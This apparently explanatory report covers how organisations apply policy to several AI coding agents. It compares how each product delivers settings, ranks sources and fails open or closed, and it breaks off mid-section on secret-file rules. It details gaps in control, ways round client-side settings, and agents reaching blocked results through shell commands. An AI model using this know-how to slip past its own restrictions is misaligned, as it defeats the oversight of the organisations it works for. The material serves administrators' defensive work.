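# Governing several AI coding tools at once: separate controls, incompatible logs and what a common layer would need

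## What are AI coding tools, and why do organisations run several at once?

AI coding tools are programs that use a large language model to help people write and change software. Early tools suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. The main products are now coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit code, run commands and call other tools to complete a software task. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% of professional developers used such agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily.

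An agent running on a developer's computer can do much of what the developer can do there, so companies want to limit what agents may do and record what they did. Each vendor supplies controls and records for its own product, which becomes a problem when a company runs products from several vendors. A company's fleet is all the coding agents that its people and systems run, from every vendor, approved or not.

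### One session, step by step

A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task. Suppose a developer opens an agent in a terminal and asks it to find out why the invoice page leaves out the last day of each month and fix it. The program on the developer's machine sends this prompt to a model, usually on a vendor's servers, along with any standing instructions stored in the repository (the project's code and its history). The model cannot act on the machine directly, so the text it returns includes a request to use a tool, for example to search for a word, open a file or run a command. The local program carries out the request and sends back the result, and the exchange repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it.

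At first, the agent mostly asks to search and read files. It searches for "invoice", opens a few files and finds a suspicious date comparison. To confirm the fault, it proposes a command, such as running the project's tests. The program then checks its permission rules, which may allow the command, forbid it, or require the program to show it to the developer for approval. After a refusal, the agent can try another route, so banning one tool may achieve little by itself. Anthropic warns administrators that denying Claude's web-fetching tool does not block web access if the agent is allowed to run shell commands, because ordinary download programs can reach any address.

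Approval is looser in practice. Zue (2026), in *How I'm writing code in 2026*, describes accepting edits automatically and freely using the option that approves a command and all similar ones in future, but not daring to turn off permission checks entirely. A command that ran "with approval" may therefore have been approved weeks earlier, when the user accepted a similar one.

After the command runs, its output goes back to the model. The agent edits the faulty file, runs the tests again and repeats the cycle if they fail. It then makes a commit, a saved set of changes with an author and a message. Zue has the agent push its work to a new branch, a separate line of the code's history, and reviews the changes there much as if a colleague had written them.

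Sessions in a vendor's cloud follow the same loop unattended. A developer assigns a task to GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, which works for up to 59 minutes on a machine that GitHub by default creates for the job and destroys afterwards. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach. People review the finished change rather than approving each command, and GitHub treats the person who started the session as the first reviewer.

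### The four products

This report uses four products as examples: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Anysphere's Cursor. IT Brew's *The most popular AI coding tools right now* dates Codex to May 2025. Microsoft owns GitHub. Verdict (2026) reports that SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, a San Francisco startup, took effect on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had already merged in February with xAI, which develops the Grok models, according to Techzine's *SpaceX acquires Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Cursor now shares an owner with one model developer but still offers models from that developer's competitors. Its *Enterprise* documentation, for example, covers access to Anthropic's Claude models.

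Each product runs in several places, called surfaces. The table lists each product's main surfaces as of early December 2026 and the share of professional developers who used it at work. The January shares come from JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), a survey of over 10,000 developers, and the later shares come from its successor, which surveyed over 15,000.

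| Product | Maker | Main surfaces | Use at work, January 2026 | Use at work, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Terminal, code editors, desktop app, Anthropic's cloud | 18% | 39% |
| Codex | OpenAI | Terminal, code editors, desktop and mobile apps, OpenAI's cloud | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | Anysphere (owned by SpaceX) | Its own editor, terminal, Cursor's cloud, Slack | 18% | 12% |
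| GitHub Copilot | GitHub (owned by Microsoft) | Code editors, terminal, GitHub's website, mobile app and cloud | 29% | 21% |

The rows overlap more than they appear to. GitHub lets teams assign tasks to Claude and Codex from its own pages, and JetBrains, which makes code editors, has built Claude, Codex and Copilot into its editors' chat window. Copilot also offers a choice of models, including Claude and Gemini. A single session can involve one company that sold the licence, another that built the agent and a third that trained the model.

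### Terms for controls and records

A control plane is the console, settings and services that administrators use to set policy for a product and monitor its use. GitHub's centres on a page named "AI controls", with separate areas for agents, Copilot and outside tools. Cursor has a dashboard, and Anthropic has an admin console. Managed settings are those an organisation deploys and a developer cannot override. Anthropic's can restrict which tools, commands and network destinations Claude Code can use. An organisation can deliver them to a laptop through the admin console, a file on disk or device management (MDM), the software companies use to install and enforce settings on employees' computers.

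An MCP server is a program that uses the Model Context Protocol to give agents access to outside tools or data, such as an issue tracker or a database. Anthropic introduced the protocol, which VentureBeat (2025) described as becoming a de facto standard. A hook is a script that a coding tool runs at a fixed point in a session, such as just before a command. Depending on the product and the script, a hook can record or block the command.

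An audit log is a record of who did what and when, kept as evidence. Its contents vary between tools. GitHub's log includes commits, policy changes and the start of agent sessions, while Cursor says its log tracks sign-ins, user management and administrative actions. Telemetry is data that a running tool sends out about its own activity. Engineers designed it to measure performance and cost, and security teams now use it too. A transcript records a session step by step, including the prompts, responses, commands and their output. Many companies also run a SIEM (security information and event management) system, such as Splunk or Microsoft Sentinel, which collects security records from many sources so that staff can search them and set alerts.

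### How many tools people use together

The headline figures in the two largest developer surveys of 2026 give each product's share of developers rather than the number of products each person uses, but they still set a minimum for the share who use more than one. JetBrains found that 39% of developers use Claude Code at work and 31% use it more than any other AI coding tool. The remaining 8% must use another tool more, so at least 8% of developers use two tools. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because this calculation leaves out developers who prefer Claude Code but also use a second tool, and those who combine two other products. JetBrains sells AI coding tools itself, though it weights its sample for region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its own products.

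Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries for its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The announcement, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), lists Claude Code at 66% and GitHub Copilot at 59% as the leading agents. It doesn't define the group these percentages describe, but if the group is the same for both, at least 25% of it uses both agents (66 plus 59, minus 100). The figures probably cover only people who already use agents, because they are much higher than JetBrains'. Respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own channels, so Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that the results may not represent developers worldwide.

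The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) directly counted the tools used by a smaller and keener group, 906 of its subscribers, and found that most use between two and four AI tools. Chris (2026), in *We're All Juggling 4 AI Tools Now and Pretending That's Normal*, reports that 70% use two to four and another 15% use five or more. These figures probably overstate the use of several coding agents at work, because the survey question, "What AI tools do you use for coding-related work?", also covers chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the survey's introduction invited answers about personal use too.

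The available counts of how many AI coding tools companies use, as opposed to individuals, come from vendors. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found in 2025 that 48% of companies were using two or more, as Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot Swamps Gemini Code Assist, Amazon Q Among Engineers* (2025) reported. That figure is old for this market. In Jellyfish's next survey (2026), the top three tools were within nine points of one another, with twelve more behind them, and Copilot had fallen from first place to third. But over half of respondents to a survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel saw at least some standardisation on fewer AI tools where they work, which can still leave two or three in use.

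A company can also end up with several products even if no developer uses more than one. If a firm's hundred developers matched JetBrains' worldwide averages, 39 would use Claude Code, 21 Copilot, 16 Codex and 12 Cursor. Real firms are more uniform, since employers choose which licences to buy, but two teams with different habits are enough to leave a company with more than one product.

### Why organisations end up with more than one

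Organisations run several tools partly because the products suit different parts of the same job. The Pragmatic Engineer describes a common arrangement in which a developer directs Claude Code from a terminal and reviews the changes in an editor open alongside it. Developers also have strong preferences. In The Pragmatic Engineer's survey, 46% of respondents named Claude Code as a tool they love using, 19% named Cursor and 9% named GitHub Copilot, so a company that buys only one of these will leave some developers without the tool they prefer.

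Bundling can favour a different tool. In the same survey, Copilot is ahead of Claude Code at large companies, which The Pragmatic Engineer attributes to Microsoft's skill at enterprise sales and at packaging Copilot with its other products. JetBrains likewise found that 40% of developers at companies with more than 5,000 employees used Copilot in January 2026, against 29% overall. Codex comes with an ordinary OpenAI subscription, and 28% of developers were already using ChatGPT for coding work. A large firm can therefore have both Copilot, which came with its Microsoft contract, and Claude Code, which its engineers requested.

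The popularity of tools also changes faster than firms' purchasing does. Claude Code's share of developers rose from roughly 3% in April–June 2025 to 39% a year later, and Cursor lost a third of its share in about six months. Orosz (2026), in *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools*, recalls that eighteen months earlier the standard approach was to buy a Copilot licence and open ChatGPT, whereas now almost every tech company seems to be changing its tools. A firm that tries a new tool before its old contract ends has two products until then, and perhaps for longer if some teams decline to switch.

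Price can be another reason to use several tools. Around 15% of respondents mentioned costs in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* (2026). Where vendors charge by the amount of text a model processes, it makes sense to use a cheaper model for simple edits and an expensive one for hard problems. The two models may come from different products.

Other reasons have less to do with developers. A company that buys another company inherits its tools, and GitHub's guidance makes separate provision for subsidiaries and acquired firms that govern themselves. Organisations can also keep an alternative in use to avoid lock-in, which would leave them dependent on one supplier's prices and decisions. VentureBeat lists lower lock-in risk among the benefits of running several vendors' agents through GitHub. Cursor's customers saw an example of this risk in August, when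 their supplier became part of a group that competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. It is hard to say how often mergers or concerns about lock-in lead organisations to run several tools, because the surveys above count tools and do not record motives.

### What an administrator can and cannot answer

If a faulty change reaches a company's payment system, the head of security may want to know which agents worked on that code in the past week and what commands they ran. GitHub's audit log marks which actions came from an agent and which session they belonged to, so an administrator can list the Copilot sessions and open their transcripts. Cursor has a different console, whose audit log covers administrative actions, so the administrator has to look for agent activity in telemetry or in whatever the company's hooks recorded. Claude Code and Codex each have their own settings and records too. With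 enough patience, the administrator may be able to find out what each of the four products did, but has to investigate each one separately.

Combining the reports from four consoles does not show everything an organisation's agents did, even if each report is accurate. The consoles do not share a list of sessions, and one piece of work may appear in two of them, as when Claude Code writes a change on a laptop and Copilot reviews it on GitHub. A developer may also have used a personal subscription that appears in none. An administrator would want to measure coverage, the share of all agent sessions that the organisation knows about, governs by policy and records. Each vendor can help count the sessions in its own product, but none can supply the total number of sessions needed to calculate that share.

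## How does each tool apply an organisation's policy, and where does the policy not reach?

An organisation's policy governs a session only if the program running that session receives the policy and obeys it. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot can each receive settings from the vendor's servers, through device management (MDM) or from a file on the computer. Cursor relies on a web dashboard and device management. Settings from a vendor's servers generally follow the developer's account, so they arrive on any computer where the developer signs in with a work account, including one the company has never set up. Settings on a device apply whichever account the developer uses there, but they can't reach a session in the vendor's cloud.

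The products also differ in how they combine several sources of policy and in what they do when a source fails to load. A control that fails open lets the tool keep running without it, while one that fails closed stops the tool, or at least the action the control governs.

### Claude Code

A company on Anthropic's Team or Enterprise plan can write its policy in the admin console, where only an Owner can edit it. Claude Code fetches these settings when it starts and checks for changes every hour. On its own devices, the company can install a macOS configuration profile, set a value in the part of the Windows registry that only administrators can edit, or put a file named managed-settings.json in a system folder. It can also use the user's own part of the Windows registry, but users can edit that without administrator rights, so Anthropic advises treating it as a convenience rather than a means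 of enforcement.

When more than one source of settings reaches the same machine, Claude Code ranks the console's settings first, then device management, then files, then the user's registry. Under its default rule, "first-wins", it uses the highest-ranked source that sets at least one policy key (a named setting) and ignores the rest. According to Anthropic's documentation of late November 2026, it ignores them even for settings that the chosen source leaves blank, and it shows no warning. To see which source is in use, someone has to run the `/status` command on that machine. From version 2.1.242, the command also lists the sources that Claude Code skipped.

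Some settings are exceptions to this rule. Recent versions enforce a ban on an MCP server from any administrator-controlled source, and they combine environment variables one at a time. Device policy takes precedence over the console for settings that fix which organisation a developer signs in to. An administrator who tests a second source by banning an MCP server in it will see the ban work, and may wrongly conclude that the source's other restrictions apply too.

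An administrator can replace the default by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to "merge" in the highest-ranked source. Claude Code then applies every administrator-controlled source. It combines lists, uses the strictest value for each lock, and uses the higher-ranked value for most other settings. Merging has its own risk, because the policy then includes the permissions in an old, forgotten file as well as its prohibitions. Anthropic recommends merging only where administrators control every lower-ranked source.

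Under the default, Claude Code ignores forbidden actions that the security team lists in a lower-ranked managed file, even though the same entries could take effect in a developer's own settings file. Developers may tighten the policy for themselves, so Claude Code adds their entries to the managed list unless the policy accepts only managed permission rules.

#### Which sessions read which settings

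Anthropic's Cowork, part of the Claude desktop app, runs its sessions on Claude Code. Anthropic's Claude Tag also runs sessions in cloud environments and has its own administration page. The table shows which sources can reach each kind of session, as of late November 2026.

| Where the session runs | Settings from the admin console | Device policy or file |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's computer (terminal, editor extensions, desktop app's Code tab) | Yes | Yes |
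| Anthropic's cloud | Yes | No |
| Cloud environment that the company hosts | Yes | Only a file in the machine image, and by default only if the console delivers no policy |
| Claude Tag in Anthropic's cloud | No | No |
| Cowork on the developer's computer | No | Yes, by default |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine on that computer | No | No |
| Cowork on Anthropic's machines | No | No |

A policy set only in the console does not reach Cowork, and one set only through device management does not reach Anthropic's cloud. Using both still leaves out Claude Tag and some Cowork sessions, although Anthropic's servers check the organisation's lists of plugin marketplaces for Cowork wherever it runs. An administrator can require Cowork to run in a virtual machine to isolate it from the rest of the computer, but the computer's Claude Code policy then no longer applies to the session.

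Even on a developer's own computer, whether the console's settings apply depends on how the developer connects. An API key from Anthropic's developer Console belongs to a separate organisation from the company's Team or Enterprise account, so an automated build job that uses such a key will not receive that account's settings. Developers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry will not receive them either, unless the company runs a gateway that delivers them. Anthropic advises companies that use several providers to deploy a device policy or file as a fallback.

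Developers can also avoid the console's settings, deliberately or by accident. If a developer's terminal sets a different address for the model, Claude Code does not fetch them. Anthropic describes these settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and warns that users of unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights. Device policies are harder to change, but a developer who is an administrator on the machine can still edit them until the management software restores the original. Sessions inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on a Windows computer, do not receive the Windows policy unless an administrator turns on inheritance.

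#### When the settings fail to load

If Claude Code cannot fetch the console's settings at startup, it uses the last copy it saved. If there is no saved copy, it starts without the console's settings and shows a warning in interactive sessions, though any device policy or file still applies. Even when the fetch succeeds, a first session can start without the settings, because Claude Code opens it while the fetch is still running. If the developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings before opening the session.

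When `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` is set, Claude Code waits at startup for a fresh copy of the remote settings and exits if it can't get one. It saves this setting with the others, so it also applies at the next launch. A new machine has no saved settings, so the administrator also needs to deploy this one through device management or a file. This works despite the default "first-wins" rule because Claude Code checks every administrator-controlled source for this setting.

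The setting affects only sessions that fetch settings from the server. A developer on Bedrock with no gateway has nothing to fetch and can start work without waiting. Everyone else is unable to start Claude Code while Anthropic's settings service is unreachable. Anthropic can also impose a similar requirement on Team and Enterprise sign-ins, so some customers may see sessions fail to start without having chosen this.

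Claude Code handles a damaged policy file more strictly than a missing one. If the file exists but isn't valid JSON, the text format that the settings use, Claude Code won't start, even when another source supplies a valid policy. If the file is missing, Claude Code runs without it. If the operating system denies access to the file and no other administrator-controlled source supplies a policy, every session starts without the file's restrictions. An administrator who tries to protect the file by making it readable only by the system's root account can therefore end up disabling it.

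If a policy file is readable but contains individual errors, Claude Code mostly defaults to the stricter behaviour. From version 2.1.282, it treats an unreadable value for certain locks as the strict value. If it can't read a list of forbidden actions, it also withholds the permissions beside that list. The minimum version number is a deliberate exception. Claude Code ignores an invalid one so that a typing error can't stop the whole company from working.

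Rollouts can also stall because some changes need the developer's approval. If a change from the console could pose a security risk, such as a new hook, Claude Code applies it only after the developer approves it in an interactive session. If the developer refuses, Claude Code exits. If Claude Code can't show the question in an interactive session, it keeps the last settings the developer approved.

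### Codex

OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, in its June 2026 version, separates "requirements", the limits developers must stay within, from "managed defaults", the settings they start with. If a requirement permits only two sandbox modes and a developer asks for a third, Codex falls back to a permitted mode and notifies the developer. Developers can change a managed default during a session, although Codex restores it at the next launch, so a restriction that an administrator sets only as a default is not enforced.

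Codex can take requirements from OpenAI's cloud, macOS device management or a system file, in that order of priority, and it merges them field by field. If the cloud policy limits sandbox modes and the file limits web search, both limits apply. If both set the same field, the cloud's value stands. An empty list counts as a value, so if the cloud policy sets an empty list of web search modes, web search is turned off and the system file can't turn it back on by listing more modes.

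Managed defaults follow a separate order of precedence: macOS device management overrides the managed file, which overrides the developer's own configuration. The June documentation does not include the cloud in that order. However, *Add cloud-managed config layer support* (joeflorencio-openai, 2026) describes a change to Codex's code, merged on 31 May, that lets OpenAI's cloud deliver ordinary configuration as well as requirements. Administrators tracing a setting's source should therefore check for a cloud layer in both configuration and requirements.

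#### Policies for groups

Codex did not originally merge rules across user groups. Under the June documentation, a person in two groups received only the first matching rule. For example, if the first rule set a read-only sandbox and the second required approval for commands, that person got the sandbox but not the approval requirement.

OpenAI has since changed how Codex applies policies. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, as it stood in November 2026, says that Codex processes policies from top to bottom and that more than one can apply to the same user. If one policy leaves a setting unconfigured, another applicable policy or the product's default supplies the value. If an administrator marks a policy "Stops after match", Codex skips everything below it, including the baseline for the whole workspace. A policy for one team can therefore remove the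 company's general restrictions from that team. The console can preview the result for a particular user, and companies that arranged their groups under the older rule have good reason to run that check again.

#### Local sessions and Codex cloud

Codex's cloud-managed requirements apply in the terminal, the desktop app and the editor extension, provided the developer signs in with ChatGPT on a Business or Enterprise plan. If the developer uses an API key or a personal subscription, only the requirements set on the device apply. OpenAI applies all three sources of requirements to its own engineers, according to its *Running Codex safely*, and other companies can do the same to cover developers who don't sign in through a company plan.

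Codex cloud, where OpenAI runs the agent on its own machines, needs separate administration. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explained in May 2026 that these sessions run in isolated containers. The container can use the network while it installs the project's dependencies, then goes offline before the agent starts, unless someone has enabled internet access for that environment. On a laptop, the operating system enforces the sandbox, and the company's requirements can tighten it. An administrator who has restricted the network on every laptop still needs to check which cloud environments have internet access. Codex cloud also requires the code to be on GitHub, so the administrator who sets it up needs access to those repositories.

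#### Does Codex continue without its requirements?

OpenAI's June documentation describes cloud requirements as "best-effort". Codex first looks for a valid saved copy. If it finds none, it tries several times to fetch the requirements and continues without them if every attempt fails. Device policies and system files still apply, but anything set only in the cloud policy does not.

Codex's published source code contradicts this account. A change dated 27 February 2026 made the terminal version fail closed, with a plan to extend this to other surfaces. Later code describes the same behaviour for Business and Enterprise accounts in general. If Codex cannot load the cloud requirements, it fails to load its configuration and does not continue. The documentation is dated after that change, so either OpenAI reversed the behaviour or, as seems likelier, nobody updated the page. The code alone doesn't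 establish what each surface does in December.

The difference matters most during a partial outage, when the model is available but the policy service isn't. A tool that fails open will then work normally but with fewer restrictions. If a laptop has no network at all, it can't reach OpenAI's models, so a missing policy does little harm. Codex's saved copy of the policy gives limited protection because the code sets it to expire after thirty minutes, so it may expire while a developer has Codex closed for lunch. Claude Code keeps its copy until the next successful fetch.

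A company can avoid relying on either account by putting essential restrictions in the system file or, on a Mac, in device management. To test the installed version on each surface, it can also remove the saved copy, block the request that fetches the requirements while leaving the model reachable, and start a session.

### Cursor

Organisations can apply policy in Cursor through two main routes, the team dashboard and device management, which mostly cover different settings. The dashboard controls settings such as which models people may use, how freely an agent may run commands, and whether Privacy Mode is compulsory. Device management controls which accounts can sign in to the installed editor, which extensions it accepts, and whether it opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Organisations on the Enterprise plan can distribute hooks by either route, but those on the Teams plan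 can do so only through device management.

The controls an administrator can enforce depend heavily on the plan. According to Cursor's August 2026 comparison, administrators on both business plans, Teams and Enterprise, can impose Privacy Mode across the organisation, but only those on Enterprise can impose the agent sandbox or restrict models and repositories. A company on Teams can only ask its developers to keep the sandbox on.

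The Allowed Team IDs setting connects the account to the computer. A developer who signs in to Cursor with a personal account works outside the company's team and its dashboard policy. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening*, as of November 2026, tells administrators to use device management to block personal accounts on company computers, so that Privacy Mode always applies. This doesn't help on a developer's own laptop. For work in Cursor's cloud, a company can also protect its repositories directly, so that only its own teams can use them with Cloud Agents.

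Cloud Agents run on machines in Cursor's cloud, where a policy on the laptop has no effect. They have their own setting for outbound network access. Enterprise administrators can lock this setting for the whole organisation and limit who may create Cloud Agents.

Grok Bot, a newer Cursor product whose bots work on hosted computers, has its own controls, on a separate dashboard page from those for the editor and Cloud Agents. If a team sets no network policy there, its bots can connect to any address. By default, bots may also run as root, the account with full control of the hosted computer, and members may route a bot's traffic through their own desktops. Except for the network policy, group settings can only loosen the general policy, so an administrator has to start with strict settings and grant exceptions. A company that restricted the editor before Grok Bot arrived can't assume that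 the same limits apply to its bots.

Cursor's hardening guide gives no order of priority between the dashboard and device management. The two mostly control different things, so conflicts are probably rare, but hooks are an obvious place to check. It also doesn't explain what the editor does if it can't fetch the dashboard's policy. It recommends a `failClosed` option for critical hooks, which implies that hooks without it fail open. Administrators who depend on a hook to block dangerous commands should set that option, then break the hook on purpose to check whether the commands are still blocked.

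Cursor's plan comparison calls Team Rules "enforceable". These rules are written instructions that the company adds to every agent's prompt, and the hardening guide advises treating them as suggestions because a model may not follow them. The company can presumably make members keep a rule switched on, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow it.

### GitHub Copilot

GitHub has two policy systems for Copilot. The older one, on the AI Controls page, controls which features people can use. If an enterprise's owner turns a feature on or off everywhere, its organisations can't override that. The owner can also enable the cloud agent only for organisations with a certain property, such as a region or department. GitHub checks that property once, when the owner saves the setting, so an organisation that later moves into a restricted category keeps its access until someone removes it.

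The newer system controls how Copilot behaves on each surface through a file called managed-settings.json, the same name as Claude Code's file. GitHub released it fully on 1 July 2026. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), an administrator keeps the file in a private repository on GitHub, and Copilot fetches it whenever the user signs in, holds it in memory and refreshes it hourly. The file adds to the AI Controls policies rather than replacing them.

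A week later, GitHub added delivery through device management and local files, as its *Deploy managed Copilot settings via MDM in VS Code and CLI* (2026) describes. The root account must own the local file, other users must not be able to write to it, and it can't be a symbolic link, which is a pointer to a file stored elsewhere. Claude Code accepts symbolic links, so a deployment script that links both products' files to a central folder will work for Claude Code but not for Copilot.

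Copilot also ranks its sources in a different order. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* puts device management first, followed by GitHub's servers, local files and the user's own settings. The order alone doesn't show whether a server setting still applies when the device policy omits it, so companies that use both should check this on a test machine.

GitHub Copilot lets enterprises allow exceptions for teams. In July, GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* described settings that applied to the whole enterprise, with no override for individual organisations. From 3 August, according to GitHub's *Enterprise team specialization for managed settings* (2026), an administrator can mark particular settings as overridable by team. If someone belongs to several teams, Copilot uses the least restrictive of the teams' values for each setting. Adding a developer to a second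 team can therefore loosen that developer's policy without anyone editing a rule. Settings not marked as overridable keep their enterprise-wide values.

#### Are agents in Visual Studio Code under GitHub's control?

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is Microsoft's code editor and one of the main places where people use Copilot. The September 2026 version of GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* states that agents in VS Code are "not managed through GitHub at all". But the same page describes managed-settings.json as a way to control agents across Copilot's surfaces, and mentions a separate policy that determines whether users have agent mode in their editors. GitHub's announcement of 3 August also lists VS Code among the places where Copilot enforces managed-settings.json.

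The sweeping statement fits the AI Controls page's list of agents and sessions, which covers work that people assign to the cloud agent on GitHub, but it doesn't fit the newer settings. An administrator can use GitHub to remove agent mode from the editor or forbid the option that runs every command without asking. GitHub can also deliver limits on plugins and MCP servers. Companies manage other agent settings separately, in VS Code's own configuration. VS Code may also contain the Claude Code and Codex extensions, which take their policy from Anthropic and OpenAI, so no single GitHub setting covers all "agents in VS Code".

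GitHub's servers supply the settings to people whose Copilot licence comes from the enterprise. The company would need a device policy or local file to apply its rules to a developer who signs in to VS Code with a personal Copilot subscription.

#### Copilot's remaining gaps

The July guide covered managed settings only for VS Code and Copilot's terminal version. On 27 July, GitHub extended the settings to the Copilot desktop app and the cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). The 3 August list of supported clients did not include Copilot in other editors, such as those from JetBrains, although GitHub said it was working to cover every Copilot client. If a company's Java developers use a JetBrains editor, their copy of Copilot might not apply the company's policy, even if the policy is written correctly.

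A surface that supports the file may not support every setting in it. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) lists the desktop app, the terminal version and VS Code as the places where Copilot enforces limits on MCP servers. It doesn't list the cloud agent, which gets its MCP servers from the settings of each repository or custom agent. GitHub has separate policies for the Claude and Codex agents on its site, so turning off Copilot's cloud agent leaves those running.

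GitHub explains failure behaviour most clearly for MCP restrictions. If the configuration is malformed or Copilot can't verify it, Copilot blocks the servers. If several layers of policy apply, a server has to pass all of them. This requirement is stricter than the rule for team exceptions, where the loosest value applies, so an administrator can't infer one rule from the other.

Changes to the file reach a running client within about an hour, or as soon as the developer restarts it. The cloud agent picks them up with its next task. Copilot keeps the server's version only in memory, so a policy that must survive a restart and a failed fetch is safer stored on the device.

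### The four systems compared

The table summarises documentation from May to early December 2026. The last column concerns policy that a product can't load or read.

| Product | Delivery | Which source wins | Main gaps | If policy fails to load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Admin console, device management, file | Console, then device management, then file. By default only the highest source counts, with some exceptions | The console misses Cowork, Claude Tag and many sessions through other providers. Device policy misses Anthropic's cloud | Uses the saved copy, or starts without the console's settings. `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` makes it exit. An invalid local file stops it |
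| Codex | OpenAI's cloud, macOS device management, file | Cloud, then device management, then file, merged field by field | Codex cloud has separate controls. Cloud requirements miss API keys and personal accounts | Continues without cloud requirements according to the June documentation. The source code indicates that it stops |
| Cursor | Dashboard, device management | No stated order between the two | Personal accounts, unless the company blocks them. Cloud Agents and Grok Bot have separate controls | Critical hooks can fail closed. The hardening guide doesn't cover a failed dashboard fetch |
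| GitHub Copilot | GitHub's servers, device management, file | Device management, then servers, then file. Enterprise feature policies override those of organisations | Editors other than VS Code, as of August. The cloud agent doesn't apply the MCP limits | Blocks MCP servers if their configuration is malformed. Companies should test a failed fetch of the whole file |

Suppose a company already has a device policy for each product and wants to change one value urgently through the vendors' consoles. In Codex, the cloud's new value replaces the device's value for that field and leaves the others alone. In Copilot, the device's value wins, so the change has no effect on those machines. In Claude Code, the new value applies, but the rest of the device policy may stop working. (The table's Codex row and this example cover requirements only, because managed defaults follow a separate order.)

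### How a restriction disappears without an error

An administrator who learned Codex first could naturally make the Claude Code mistake. Suppose a requirements file on every laptop forbids Codex to read files ending in `.env`, which often contain passwords. The administrator also uses OpenAI's console to limit which approval settings developers can choose. The two sources set different fields, so Codex merges them and applies both restrictions.

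The administrator then sets up Claude Code in the same way, with a managed-settings.json file on every laptop that denies access to `.env` files. The rule works because the file is the only source of policy. A month later, a colleague uses Anthropic's console to set how many days Claude Code keeps old session data, and changes nothing else.

That one value makes the console the highest-ranked source with a policy key. When Claude Code next fetches its settings, within about an hour, it adopts the console's policy and ignores the file. The rule about `.env` files then stops applying, possibly in the middle of a session. Claude Code shows no error because both policies are valid, and its diagnostic command, `claude doctor`, finds no invalid entries to report. Only `/status` shows the problem, by listing the console as the source in use and the file as skipped.

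A build server that uses a Console API key doesn't receive the company's console settings, so it continues to use its local file. If the administrator tests the restriction there, it appears to work and the mistake goes unnoticed.

The administrator can repair the policy in two ways. The first is to set `managedSourcesBehavior` to "merge" in the console, which makes Claude Code combine the two sources and restores the rule on any machine with version 2.1.242 or later. Putting that setting in the laptop's file would do nothing, because a lower-ranked source can't turn on merging. The second is to copy the rule about `.env` files into the console's settings. This also works on older versions and extends the rule to sessions in Anthropic's cloud, which never read the laptop's file.

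## Can one rule be made to mean the same thing in every tool?

Even when every product has loaded its policy, one written rule can end up restricting different actions in each of them. Suppose a company adopts three rules for all its coding agents:

1. No agent may read SSH keys, which let their holder sign in to servers and code repositories, or `.env` files.
2. A person must approve before an agent pushes code, meaning that it sends commits to a shared repository.
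3. Agents may use only two MCP servers, one for the company's documents and one for its support tickets.

The table rates how well each product's own settings express these rules on a developer's computer. "Exact" means the settings cover the whole rule, "partial" means they leave a known way around it, and "missing" means the vendor's guidance describes no setting for it. The ratings are based on documentation from May to November 2026 and assume that the settings reached the computer.

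| Rule | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading of `.env` files or SSH keys | Exact with the sandbox on, otherwise partial | Exact on macOS and Linux, partial on native Windows | Partial | Missing |
| A person approves every push | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Only two MCP servers | Exact | Exact | Exact if the allowlist checks more than a server's name | Partial |

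None of the three rules has an exact translation in all four products. The push rule looks the simplest, but it has no exact translation in any of them.

### Secret files

An agent can open a file with the product's built-in file reader, or it can run a command such as `cat .env` or a short Python script. A control on the file reader doesn't necessarily cover commands.

Claude Code has a separate control for each route. According to the University of Vermont, whose guide dates from August, permission rules govern the built-in file tools, while the sandbox governs shell commands and every program they start. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, from a company that sells security advice on these tools, adds that Claude Code copies banned `Read` paths into the sandbox's own list. The first rule therefore needs a ban and a working sandbox:

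```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(**/.env)", "Read(**/*.env)", "Read(**/.env.*)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "allowManagedReadPathsOnly": true }
  }
}
```

The sandbox is off by default. If it can't start, Claude Code normally shows a warning and runs commands without it, but `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead. A developer's own list of readable paths overrides the sandbox's ban unless a setting prevents this. The sandbox runs only on macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux, so a developer on native Windows has only the permission rules.

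Codex needs less text, because one requirement covers both routes on macOS and Linux:

```toml
[permissions.filesystem]
deny_read = ["/**/*.env", "/**/.env.*", "~/.ssh"]
```

According to OpenAI's June documentation, this ban covers only Codex's direct file tools on native Windows, so a program started by a shell command can still read the file. That limit may be out of date. *feat(sandbox): add Windows deny-read parity* (viyatb-oai, 2026), a code change OpenAI merged on 12 May, extends read bans to such programs when Codex uses its stronger "elevated" Windows sandbox. The weaker sandbox can't enforce them, so Codex refuses to run commands there while a ban is in place. An administrator can check a given version by asking Codex to run `type .env` on a Windows laptop that holds a dummy `.env` file.

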